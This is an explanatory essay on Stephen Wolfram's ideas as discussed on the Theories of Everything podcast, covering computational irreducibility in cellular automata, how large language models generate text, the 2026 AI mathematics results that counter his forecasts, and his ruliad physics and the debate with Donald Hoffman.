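# Stephen Wolfram on the Theories of Everything podcast: computation, language models and the future of AI

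## The episodes and the idea of computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist, computer scientist and businessman, the founder and chief executive of Wolfram Research and the creator of the mathematics software Mathematica. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he argued that very simple programs can behave in very complicated ways, and that science should study them for their own sake. More recently his Wolfram Physics Project has tried to derive the laws of physics from such programs. Curt Jaimungal hosts Theories of Everything, a podcast of long, technical interviews with researchers in physics, mathematics, philosophy and the study of consciousness. Wolfram has appeared on it at least five times:

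- Theories of Everything's *Stephen Wolfram on Crypto, Aliens, Blackholes, Infinity, Consciousness*, a first interview of just over two hours, mostly about the Physics Project. It came out before the lecture that follows, whose description links to it.
- A lecture of about an hour at MindFest, a conference at Florida Atlantic University, released on 27 March 2023. The chapter list from Theories of Everything includes "How ChatGPT works" and "Irreducible computation and AI".
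- An interview on observers and entropy, 2 hours 43 minutes, released on 20 February 2024.
- A three-hour conversation with the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, released on 20 June 2024. Its subject was consciousness and the ruliad, Wolfram's name for the single object formed by running all possible computational rules in all possible ways.
- An interview of at least an hour and forty minutes from September 2025, the latest of the five. It circulates under several titles, among them *Founder of Cellular Automata Unifies Biology, Computation, & Physics* and the one on a repost of its description, Lifeboat Foundation's *How Simple Rules Shatter Scientific Intuition*.

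The Wolfram Physics Project's *Podcasts, Discussions & Interviews* gives the dates and lengths of the two 2024 episodes. No transcript of any of the five episodes has been found. Their descriptions and chapter lists show which subjects came up, but the arguments have to be taken from Wolfram's essays and other interviews.

Wolfram discusses what he calls computational irreducibility in the first interview, in the MindFest lecture and again in 2025. It is the idea that for many processes, the only way to find out what happens is to let them run. His views on AI depend heavily on this idea, so it is worth examining closely in the small case where he first encountered it.

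### Rule 30 and rule 90

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change in steps, each by a fixed rule that depends only on the cell and its neighbours. In the simplest kind the cells form a row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on three cells: itself, the one to its left and the one to its right. Three cells have eight possible colourings. A rule assigns black or white to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, and Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight answers as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110. It also has a short formula:

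new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of them is. Start with a single black cell on an endless white row and the first rows are these:

```
       1
      111
     11001
    1101111
   110010001
```

The third row comes from the second, which is 111 with white cells on both sides. The middle cell is black and has a black cell to its left, so its next value is 1 XOR 1 = 0. The white cell just past the right-hand end has a black cell to its left and a white cell to its right, so it becomes 1 XOR 0 = 1. Repeating this calculation for every cell in each new row produces the whole pattern.

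The left side of the pattern soon settles into stripes, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on) does not. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) counted 500,025,038 black cells in the column's first billion, about what a fair coin would give, and reported that no statistical test he tried had found a significant departure from randomness. His company used rule 30 to generate random numbers for many years.

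Rule 90 is just as easy to state, since it leaves out the centre cell: new cell = left XOR right. Starting from one black cell, it gives 1, 101, 10001, 1010101. XOR is addition modulo 2, which keeps only whether the sum is odd, so each cell is the sum modulo 2 of the two cells diagonally above it. Pascal's triangle is built by the same addition, without the modulo 2. Rule 90 therefore draws Pascal's triangle with the odd entries black and the even entries white (the cells in between stay white). This gives a formula for the pattern: after *n* steps, the cell reached from the start by *k* moves right and *n* − *k* moves left has the value of the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*) modulo 2.

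Finding a cell's value doesn't require computing the binomial coefficient either, because the coefficient is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *k* lines up with a 1 in the binary form of *n*. For *n* = 5, which is 101 in binary, this holds for *k* = 1 (001) but not for *k* = 2 (010), so C(5, 1) = 5 is odd and C(5, 2) = 10 is even. A million has twenty binary digits, so finding any cell in row one million takes about twenty comparisons, while running the rule takes a million steps.

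No one has found anything like this for rule 30, though the difference between the two kinds of rule is tiny. If the three cells are *p*, *q* and *r*, rule 30 is *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* modulo 2. Without the *qr* term, it becomes rule 150, for which, as Wolfram points out, traditional algebra gives a complete theory. In the column next to the centre of rule 150's pattern, the colour at step *n* depends only on whether *n*, in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros.

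How disordered a rule's output looks is a poor guide to whether the rule has a shortcut. The successive powers of 3, written in base 6 with one per line, look disordered, though their digits follow a cellular automaton rule exactly. Repeated squaring reaches 3ⁿ, and so any digit on line *n*, in about log *n* multiplications instead of *n*. This shortcut comes from the associativity of multiplication, which is not visible in the picture. Wolfram uses this example himself and grants that a similar shortcut could turn up for rule 30.

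### Irreducibility, universality and equivalence

A process is computationally irreducible if no method much shorter than running it step by step gives its outcome, though somewhat shorter methods may exist. For example, finding the *n*th cell of rule 30's middle column by brute force takes on the order of *n*² cell updates. Wolfram accepts that known regularities could reduce this somewhat, but he suspects that no method gets below order *n*.

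An irreducible process can still have pockets of reducibility, features that a shortcut predicts, and rule 30 has good ones at its edges. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the site of an independent project on the prize problems, describes one on the supposedly disordered right-hand side. White triangles line that edge. One begins on each even-numbered row, and it is wider the more times the row's number can be divided evenly by 2. This happens because every diagonal parallel to the edge repeats, with a period that is a power of 2. But the periods grow quickly, and the 54th diagonal from the right repeats only every 4,194,304 rows. As the pattern grows, the middle column moves deeper into these diagonals, so the order at the edge doesn't help predict it.

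Wolfram bases his argument that irreducibility is common, and not a quirk of a few odd rules, on universal computation, the ability of a system, given suitable input, to carry out any computation that any computer can. Laptops have this ability, and so does rule 110, another of the 256 rules. Rule 110 produces small modular structures, and the proof of its universality arranges them in the first row so that they reproduce a system already known to be universal. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) shows that even simpler rules are enough. Three trivial rules, none of which distinguishes left from right, emulate rule 110 when they alternate along the row, and random starting rows settle into its behaviour more than 90% of the time. In 2007 Wolfram also offered a prize for determining whether a very small Turing machine (an idealised computer that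 reads and writes symbols on a tape) was universal, and within about four months a solver had shown that it was.

He generalises from cases like these to the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost all processes that are not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. This is supposed to imply irreducibility, because a predictor would need more powerful computation than the process itself to predict it faster than it runs. If rule 30, the weather, a brain and a laptop are all equally powerful, no predictor can do this.

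The September 2025 interview has a chapter titled "Computational 'Animals' Are Always Smarter Than We Are". The "animals" are presumably simple programs of this sort, which keep doing things that the person studying them did not foresee. Wolfram's essays contain many examples. One Turing machine with three internal states, number 1955095 in his catalogue, halts after a modest number of steps for every input up to 41 but runs for ever on 42. "Smarter" is an overstatement, though, because under the Principle the observer and the program are computationally equal. The program still surprises the observer because an equal can't predict its behaviour faster than the program produces it.

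The step from equivalence to irreducibility is looser than it sounds, as Wolfram partly concedes in the prize essay. Universality guarantees that *some* starting condition makes a system perform a given computation. It doesn't guarantee that a particular start, such as a single black cell, will do so, or determine how long a particular result takes. Two systems that can compute the same things can differ greatly in speed. The Principle is also hard to test, because "obviously simple" is a judgement. Logicians have known since the 1950s of problems that no program can solve in general but that are still strictly easier than predicting a universal computer. They had to construct those problems for the purpose, which fits Wolfram's "almost all", but the existence of such problems means that the Principle is a conjecture about what turns up in practice and could not be a law of logic.

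### What anyone has proved

Wolfram never gave irreducibility an exact formal definition. His original wording, that one can reach step *n* only by going through all the earlier steps, is easy to get around. A program could run rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap them back at the end. It would technically avoid the earlier steps because it never produces the actual rows, but it would save no work. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) raises the general objection that a usable definition has to cover routes whose steps are "not too different" from the real ones, and therefore has to specify what "not too different" means.

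Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a formal definition of irreducibility. Roughly, a function *f* on the whole numbers is irreducible if no program can compute *f*(*n*) without following approximately the same path as a program that computes *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n*). They proved that no program can compute the *n*th state of such an object faster than the simulation itself, which matches the informal idea. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) refined the definition and cited earlier work suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible depends on how it is represented. The powers of 3 are a fair example of this concern.

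Other researchers have settled for a cruder definition. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* adopts, "for lack of a better choice", a weak one that equates irreducibility with undecidability. A question is undecidable if no procedure is guaranteed to answer it in finite time; the standard example is whether an arbitrary program ever halts. The first podcast interview has a chapter on irreducibility versus undecidability, and the two differ in the case of rule 30. The colour of the middle cell at step one million is decidable, because anyone can run the rule and look, whereas irreducibility concerns whether the answer can be found with less computation.

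So the concept can be made precise. Whether rule 30 falls under it is another matter, and there Wolfram has only a strong suspicion. On 1 October 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for three questions about the middle column:

1. Does it never become periodic?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does computing the *n*th cell take at least order *n* effort?

The third question is about irreducibility. If its answer is yes, the answer to the first is also yes, because if the column ever started repeating, the position of *n* within the cycle would give the result almost at once.

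The closest thing to progress Wolfram could report was Erica Jen's 1986 theorem that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. The proof for neighbouring columns is short. In Rule 30, a cell's new colour and the old colours of that cell and its right-hand neighbour determine the old colour of its left-hand neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine every column to their left, and if both repeated from some row onwards, so would all of those columns. A column far enough to the left would still be white when the repetition began and would stay white for one full period, so it would have to stay white for ever. But the pattern's left edge is always black and moves one cell further left with each row, so it eventually reaches that column. The first prize question remained open because it concerns a single column, and this argument needs two.

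A billion random-looking cells do not prove that a column will stay random. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays at one value for at least the next million. He doubts that rule 30 does anything like this, but he has no proof. In October 2026 Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler still listed all three problems as open. The burst of AI-generated mathematics that month does not seem to have resolved them either. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's selection from OpenAI's results (Fortnow, 2026, in *OpenAI Math Collection*) covers well over a hundred papers in computer science, combinatorics and logic, and has no entry on rule 30.

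Proving a *lower* bound, which means showing that no method can beat a given speed, is among the hardest things to do in computer science. Wolfram instead asks a smaller question that he can answer by checking every case. In January 2026, his *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* examined all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols. About 1.45 million of them appear to halt on every input, and together they compute some 18,000 different functions. Around 13,000 machines compute a function that no other machine of that size computes, apart from a trivial variant. For those functions, the machine's running time is therefore the best possible at that size.

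Wolfram describes these results as proofs of "restricted forms" of irreducibility, and the restriction is severe. One of the machines, number 1342057, adds to its input an amount that depends only on the input's remainder when divided by 16. In the worst case it takes about 2ⁿ steps for an *n*-digit binary input, and no other three-state machine computes the same function. But a slightly larger machine, with room for a sixteen-entry table and an ordinary adding routine, would need only about *n* steps. Extra size does not always help this much. Wolfram tried every three-state machine on one function that two-state machines compute in quadratic time, and ten were slightly faster, but none improved on quadratic growth.

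The remaining argument is that people have looked for a shortcut through rule 30 for four decades and found none. This is some evidence that no shortcut exists, but it is harder to say how much after October 2026, when the results in Fortnow's selection included a way to multiply *n*-digit numbers in fewer than order *n* log *n* steps. Specialists had long conjectured that this was impossible, and far more people had searched for that shortcut than have searched for one through rule 30.

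## How Wolfram explains large language models

According to the chapter timings from Theories of Everything, Wolfram spent about a minute and a half of his MindFest lecture on how ChatGPT works, then nearly eight minutes on AI and irreducibility. A month earlier, he had published a longer account, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (Wolfram, 2023), in which he explains the mechanism piece by piece and then argues about what it can and can't do.

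### From text to the next token

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A program adds the prediction to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Wolfram's example is the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to". He ran it through GPT-2, a 2019 model small enough for a desktop computer, and these were the five most probable next words:

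| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| learn | 4.5% |
| predict | 3.5% |
| make | 3.2% |
| understand | 3.1% |
| do | 2.9% |

The five add up to only 17.2%. Thousands of other words share the rest.

There isn't enough text to find these probabilities by counting how often each word follows a given phrase. With 40,000 common words there are 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion triples, while Wolfram puts a crawl of the web at a few hundred billion words. Most long phrases have never been written before, so the model has to estimate their probabilities.

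ChatGPT at that time ran on a version of GPT-3, a much larger network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. Wolfram's essay, which the Wolfram Institute also hosts, breaks its calculation into these steps:

1. The text so far becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words such as "ing" and "ized". There are about 50,000 different tokens, each with its own number.
2. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers in GPT-3 and 768 in GPT-2. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "alligator" lies close to "crocodile", and "turnip" far from "eagle". A second vector encodes the token's position in the text, and the network adds the two together.
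3. The vectors pass through a stack of attention blocks, 96 in GPT-3 and 12 in GPT-2. Each block mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector and then puts the result through an ordinary neural-network layer.
4. The network converts the last vector in the sequence into a probability for every possible next token.
5. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and returns to the first step.

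Attention distinguishes this design, the transformer, from older networks. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. An attention head scores each earlier token for its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and blends the tokens' vectors in those proportions. The scores depend on the text, so the same head can draw on a word two places back in one sentence and forty places back in another. GPT-3 has 96 attention heads in every block.

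A setting called temperature, *T*, governs the choice in step 5. If the network's raw score for token *i* is *z*ᵢ, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). In the table, "learn" is 1.55 times as likely as "do". If the table is for *T* = 1, the ratio rises to 1.73 at *T* = 0.8 and 2.41 at *T* = 0.5, and the probability of "learn" approaches 1 as *T* approaches zero. Wolfram reports that always taking the top word gives flat text that soon repeats itself, and that 0.8 seems to work best for essays, though he knows of no theory that explains why.

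Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program takes a passage of real text, hides what comes next and compares the network's prediction with the hidden word, so nobody has to label the text. The usual measure of error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right word. If the right word was "learn" and the network gave it a probability of 4.5%, the loss is 3.1. At 9% it would be 2.4. The program uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate, for all the weights at once, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly that way. It repeats this over a few hundred billion words.

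People then rate the model's replies, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the developers use its predictions to tune the model. Wolfram thinks this stage matters a good deal because longer answers tend to wander without it.

### Is language simpler than it looks?

None of this machinery contains a rule of grammar or a fact about the world. Wolfram infers from its success that language, and the thinking behind it, must have much more regular structure than anyone had realised. People had assumed that writing an essay was too hard for a computer. Wolfram thinks ChatGPT can do it because the problem is "computationally shallower" than it seemed, not because computers had become vastly more powerful.

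Grammar accounts for part of the structure. Wolfram used a toy language made only of brackets that must balance to test how well a transformer learns grammar. A network with one attention block learned very little. With two blocks and about ten million examples, it did well on short sequences, but it still gave a 15% probability to a closing bracket where none could go. It failed on long sequences, which require counting. English is easier, because nearby words give plenty of hints.

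Grammar alone doesn't exclude nonsense such as "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish". Wolfram suspects that there is also a "semantic grammar", a fairly simple set of rules for which concepts can go together (objects can move, for instance), and that ChatGPT has implicitly learned much of it. If someone could write the rules down, a far smaller and more transparent program might do much of what an LLM does.

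This last step is doubtful. The success of LLMs shows that language has regularities that a network can exploit, but it may not be possible to state them briefly. By Wolfram's own figures, GPT-3 has roughly one weight for every word of its training text, which he admits is not much compression. He also plotted the paths that sentences take through the space of vectors, hoping to see something like laws of motion, and got what he called "a mess". In September 2026 he was still writing that LLMs represent the ideas in their training text in a way "we don't yet scientifically understand".

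### Learning without a mechanism

Wolfram's own next piece of research made simple laws look less likely. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, published in August 2024, replaced neural networks with systems simple enough to draw. His "rule arrays" are cellular automata in which each cell follows one of two rules at each step, and the choice of rule at each position corresponds to a weight in a neural network. He trains them crudely, by switching one random position to the other rule, running the array, and keeping the change unless the result is further from the goal.

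This was enough for a surprising range of tasks. The procedure found many arrays that produce a pattern that grows from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Other arrays took 50,000 mutations to learn a numerical function with jumps, where the position of a black cell in the first row stands for *x* and its position in the last row for *f*(*x*). Arrays built from the logical operations AND and XOR could learn any function of three inputs that gives 0 when all the inputs are 0, including the one that defines rule 30. A small discrete version of a transformer learned to continue a sine wave but failed on a more complicated curve.

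The successful arrays don't look engineered. A person can make a pattern stop at step 50 by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place. Random mutation usually missed that solution and found a tangled pattern that happened to stop at step 50, with a different one on each run. Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones found lying around instead of from bricks made to fit. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. Simple programs produce such a variety of complicated behaviour that a search can usually find pieces that do the job.

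The description of the September 2025 podcast episode, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, calls the stones "lumps". It credits Wolfram with connecting evolution and modern AI "through coarse fitness and assembled 'lumps' of computation". Natural 20, a newsletter, uses the fuller phrase "lumps of irreducibility" in its report on another interview with him.

The rule arrays grew out of a model of evolution. In that model, a three-colour cellular automaton has a rule with 27 entries, random mutation changes one entry at a time, and selection keeps any change that doesn't move the pattern's lifetime further from 40 steps. "Coarse fitness" presumably means that the goal specifies only the lifetime, not how the pattern achieves it, so many solutions exist. The episode chapter titled "My 40-Year Failed Experiment That Finally Worked (Thanks to AI)" probably refers to 1985, when Wolfram tried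 and failed to build a cellular automaton that could learn. Wolfram (2026) has since extended the biological work in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, which proposes "ruliobiology", an account of living forms in terms of natural selection, adaptive evolution and computational irreducibility.

The experiments are good evidence that learning needs neither calculus nor a neural network, and that it often ends in solutions without a readable design. The claim that the lumps are *irreducible* has weaker support. Wolfram infers it largely from how complicated the pictures look, but the powers of 3 in base 6 also look disordered, and they have a shortcut. For the three-input functions, a table with eight entries gives the array's answer at once, so the answer is predictable even though the inside of the array may be complicated.

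It is also unclear how far the results apply to LLMs. When Wolfram trained his arrays on the numerical function by always making the single best change, the nearest equivalent to how real networks train, they quickly got stuck. Large networks mostly don't, so the two kinds of system differ in at least one important way.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

Wolfram's best-known claim about the limits of LLMs follows from how they generate each token. GPT-3 uses each of its 175 billion weights once per token. The longest path through the network has about 400 layers, and the network has no internal loops, so a hard question gets no more computation per token than an easy one.

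Even on the generous assumption that each layer could advance rule 30 by five rows, one pass through the network would only reach row 2,000. If rule 30 has no shortcut, no amount of training would let the network work out the middle cell of row one million in a single pass. It could memorise particular answers, but it would not have room for all of them. Wolfram adds that training works against long computations, because a network learns by finding regularities and irreducible processes have few. He concludes that the more computation a system can do, the harder it is to train.

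But a model isn't limited to one pass. Wolfram acknowledges in his 2023 essay that there is an "outer loop", in which every token the model writes becomes part of its next input. This is why it helps a model to write out its reasoning before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. To find a cell of rule 30, the model can write out the rows one after another, using the text as working memory. Each new cell depends on only three cells in the row above, so a few layers can compute it easily. After a thousand tokens, the chain of computation can be 400,000 layers long instead of 400.

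The method is slow and fragile. The first thousand rows of rule 30 contain a million cells, and a model that got 99.99% of them right would still make about a hundred mistakes, each of which could corrupt the rows below. The model would do much better to write a ten-line program, have an ordinary computer run it and read the result. So Wolfram's advice that LLMs should call outside tools is sound for this kind of problem, even though the fixed depth of the network doesn't make it necessary.

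In a livestream on 31 October 2025, Wolfram said his company's technology was "by a rather large margin" the best tool for an LLM to call. He sells it, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the argument from irreducibility supports any programming language equally well. He argues that Wolfram Language in particular suits LLMs because it has built-in data about real things such as cities, its consistent design makes a model's guesses about it more likely to be right, and people can read short pieces of it. Readability matters because he recommends that a person describe a task vaguely, let the LLM turn the description into code, and check the code before building on it. These are reasonable design arguments, but he offered no comparison with other languages.

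In the same livestream he said that LLMs, like people, "don't manage to run code in their brains". This is right for a single pass through the model, apart from very short programs, but too strong for a model that writes out its steps, which can follow a program line by line as a person can with pencil and paper. He dismissed chain of thought and several other techniques as incremental improvements that hadn't "hit anything out of the park". He said there could be further breakthroughs, perhaps in robotics, but that one that would let AI immediately do all of mathematics and science was "just not how things work".

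### The proofs of 2026

Within a year AI systems were solving famous open problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, though credit for the method is in dispute. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

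These results are compatible with the narrow claim about fixed computation per token, because all the agents' work, 88 hours by ten thousand agents or about a century of agent time, went through the outer loop. But they count against the conclusion that Wolfram drew from that claim, and written-out reasoning has turned out to be worth far more than "incremental" suggests. In 2023 he wrote that a neural network would not be able to work things out in mathematical science unless it used an ordinary computational system as a tool, and he expected ChatGPT to fail at sophisticated formal logic for the same reason that it failed at matching brackets. He could reply that the agents of 2026 did use tools, especially Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. But a checker can only confirm a proof that something else has come up with, and Lean was sometimes used only after a proof had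 been found. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later.

The forecast went wrong because proving a theorem usually means finding a shortcut, which is a different task from running an irreducible process. The formula for rule 90 is one such shortcut, and someone had to notice the link with Pascal's triangle to find it. Mathematicians mostly work on questions where they hope to find shortcuts, and irreducibility doesn't limit how good a machine can become at finding the pockets of reducibility that exist. Some of the 2026 results are literally new shortcuts. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method for deciding whether a certain kind of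 logical formula can be true. One of the company's models found the core of the method without human input. Many specialists had assumed that every such method must take exponential time. Wolfram did say in the livestream that irreducibility affects only part of mathematics and that some results allow an "intuitive jump", but he seems to have badly underestimated how much of mathematics it leaves unaffected.

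Wolfram (2026) gave his fullest response so far on 28 September, between the Navier–Stokes announcement and the October results. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, he concedes that AI is "unquestionably useful" to mathematicians. He values it most for searching the literature by theme, but grants that it can also reach surprising conclusions by combining results from different papers. A person may have read hundreds of papers, but an AI has effectively read millions, so it can try huge numbers of these combinations with little effort.

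He does not accept that mathematicians can therefore hand over their research. He recalls that people also predicted the end of mathematics in 1988, when Mathematica came out. The program did take over symbolic integration, and mathematicians went on to harder things. He argues that great mathematics is defined above all by its questions, which come from human imagination. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners had made a related point earlier that month in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called this only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

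This defence differs from the one he offered in 2023, when the obstacle was the amount of computation a network can do, which can be measured. The obstacle is now the choice of what to work on, which has nothing to do with fixed-depth networks or irreducibility. This is largely a fair description of 2026, since people posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the local smoothing conjecture long before any AI worked on them. It is less clear why the choice should stay with people. Wolfram suggested in the October 2025 livestream that an LLM might one day sort through automatically generated theorems and pick out those mathematicians would find interesting, though he said this hadn't really happened yet.

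## The ruliad, other minds and AI rights

Wolfram's view that people have to choose the questions comes from his theory of the ruliad, which contains every possible computation and so gives no basis for preferring one over another. In a TED AI talk, *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*, Wolfram (2023) said that automation keeps opening up new directions in the ruliad and that there is "no abstract way to choose between them".

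### From one rule to all rules

The Wolfram Physics Project, which he announced in April 2020, starts from the idea that space consists of separate elements, "atoms of space", with no properties except their links to one another. A rule repeatedly rewrites small pieces of this network. One rule Wolfram has used as an illustration applies where a point *x* has links to *y* and *z*. It removes the link from *x* to *y* and adds a new point with links from all three. Each rewrite makes the network slightly larger, and from far enough away a big network might look like continuous space.

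A rule can usually apply in several places, and the project follows every possible order of rewriting. This is easier to see with strings of letters. Take the two replacements A → AB and BB → A, and start from A:

```
A
AB
ABB
ABBB    AA
ABBBB   AAB   ABA
```

ABB is the first string that can be rewritten in two ways. Replacing the A gives ABBB, and replacing the BB gives AA. The two histories merge one step later, because ABBB and AA can each become AAB or ABA. Wolfram treats identical results as a single state, so the histories form a network that branches and merges. He identifies this branching with quantum mechanics.

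The last step is to use every rule as well as every order. If a rule may only replace one letter with two or two letters with one, there are 16 possible rules for A and B, and one can run them all together. The ruliad drops all such restrictions and includes every rule, every starting state and unlimited steps. In *The Concept of the Ruliad* (2021), Wolfram explained that he wanted this because, if he ever found the one rule that runs the universe, he would face the question "Why this rule, and not another?", which needs no answer if every rule runs.

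He also says that the ruliad is unique and strings, networks and Turing machines all lead to the same final object. He bases this on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is itself a conjecture, and he acknowledges that the mathematics is at a very early stage.

### Why observers would see familiar physics

If everything computable happens, it is puzzling that the world seems to follow definite laws. Wolfram's explanation is that an observer sees only a small sample of the ruliad, and that the observer's limited computing power and belief that it persists through time determine what the sample looks like. His *Observer Theory* (December 2023) describes observing as a counterpart to computing, which produces new states. Observing treats many different states as the same, as a piston does when it turns countless molecular impacts into one pressure.

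His clearest case is the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder, or entropy, tends to increase. Suppose 100 gas molecules start in the left half of a box. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to distribute them between the halves, or about 10³⁰. Only one of these has every molecule on the left, while about 10²⁹ have exactly fifty on each side, so the gas spreads out. But the laws of mechanics also work backwards. If something reversed every molecule's velocity, the gas would return to the left half. So the spread-out gas still contains a complete record of its orderly start and isn't really random.

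Wolfram answers that an observer like us can't read the record, because that would require tracing all the collisions back, which he thinks is computationally irreducible. The observer has to treat the molecules as random, and so sees entropy rise. Johnson (2024), on a personal blog, concludes that the second law is man-made and not universal. That is a little too strong, since any observer with the same limits, human or not, would find the same law.

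But irreducibility may matter less here than Wolfram thinks. If the molecules passed through one another without colliding, a simple formula would give each one's position at any time, and the gas would still spread evenly through the box. The observer's problem would then be the number of molecules to track. The observer's limits also don't explain, by themselves, why the gas started out orderly.

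Wolfram extends the argument to the rest of physics by analogy. Atoms of space take the place of molecules, and a limited observer sees only their combined effect, which is smooth space. Wolfram (2021) says in *What Is Consciousness?* that the need for a coherent view then yields "exactly relativity". In the quantum case, the observer's brain branches along with the universe, but it spans many branches and averages them into one history. This works only if separated branches can merge again, as they did in the string example. Wolfram expects the ruliad to guarantee this because it contains every rule that could undo a separation. *The Wolfram Physics Project*, the Wolfram Institute's update after the first year, describes general relativity, quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics as the three known slices of reducibility in an irreducible universe.

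### Is there any evidence?

A theory in which every rule runs risks predicting nothing, because some rule will produce any given observation. Wolfram can reply that his predictions come from the observer's traits and not from the ruliad alone. *Is this viable physics?*, a sympathetic discussion on the forum LessWrong, finds the value of his work in the claim that much of physics is "generic", meaning that it comes out the same whatever the underlying rule. A proof that the observer's two traits lead to Einstein's equations and exclude the alternatives would be a major result.

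The traits are too loosely defined for that at present. Every observer is made of different elements from one moment to the next, so it persists only in that it counts those elements as the same thing. Wolfram admits that this is circular and that he needs some further assumption to avoid the circularity. In *Ruliology*, Rickles, Elshatlawy and Arsiwalla (2023) ask what kind of object the ruliad is, what its observers are and how exactly they sample it. Two of the three are affiliated with Wolfram Research, so the questions are not hostile. *Ruliology* also identifies a limitation on any model of reality that has to include the people making it.

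Physicists outside the project have been harsher. Adam Becker collected their reactions in *Physicists Criticize Stephen Wolfram's Theory of Everything* (Scientific American, May 2020). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the model mostly reproduces what Wolfram's team put into it, like a magician who assumes a rabbit in the hat and then marvels when it comes out. Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, called the successes "at best, qualitative", a remark Robitzki also reported for Futurism. Jonathan Gorard, who worked with Wolfram on the project, partly agreed that "we're just kind of fitting things", but said this was preparation for a systematic search for the right rule. Wolfram replied that the model already reproduces special and general relativity and the core results of quantum mechanics, which are the source of physics' precise predictions.

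These comments predate Wolfram's 2021 account of the ruliad, which addresses one complaint, that nobody had found the right rule, by removing the need to find one. But the account doesn't supply the numbers the critics wanted.

Theories of Everything's chapter list for the February 2024 podcast episode includes a chapter of about eleven and a half minutes called "Where is the Evidence for Wolfram's Physics?", but doesn't include his answer. In his TED talk four months earlier, he had mentioned one possible test, looking for places where space doesn't have exactly three dimensions. A network's dimension depends on how quickly the number of points within *r* steps grows as *r* increases. The number grows like *r*² on a flat sheet and *r*³ in ordinary space, but a network could also have an exponent of 3.01. Wolfram said only that physicists "just might" be able to detect such deviations. He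 didn't say how large they would be, so a search that found nothing wouldn't count against his theory. This is weak support for his statement in the same talk that it is now "pretty clear" the universe is computational.

### The disagreement with Hoffman

In June 2024 Wolfram discussed his theory with Donald Hoffman, whose starting point is the opposite of Wolfram's. In Theories of Everything's *Consciousness vs The Ruliad*, Hoffman argues that consciousness is fundamental and that people perceive only a user interface, not reality itself. His theory describes a network of "conscious agents" whose experiences follow one another with set probabilities. A table lists these probabilities, such as the chance that an experience of red will lead to one of green. Hoffman hopes to derive physics from this network. Murphy's *When Stephen Wolfram Debated Donald Hoffman* (2026) quotes the conversation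 at length.

Hoffman said it was "not logically possible" to start with unconscious ingredients and end up with consciousness, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Leibniz. Wolfram answered that in 1980 he wouldn't have known how a mind could come from something mindless either. The computer experiments he began in 1981 showed him that his intuition about simple rules was completely wrong. This is a good reason to distrust intuition about what simple rules can do. But Hoffman was talking about experience, and the complicated behaviour those experiments produced, such as the surprising pattern of rule 30, gives no hint of how something could come to feel.

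Wolfram did better when he asked for a definition of consciousness that he could test on an LLM, and he accepted that the result might be no. He objected that Hoffman dismissed LLMs as regurgitating what went into them while claiming that people do something else. Hoffman conceded that he owed Wolfram a mathematically precise theory that could try to provide such a test, and said he was working on it.

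Wolfram's theory has the same gap. In *Observer Theory* he says that nobody can tell from the outside whether a system contains an observer, because that would require having the system's experience. He says people can therefore only extrapolate from their own case.

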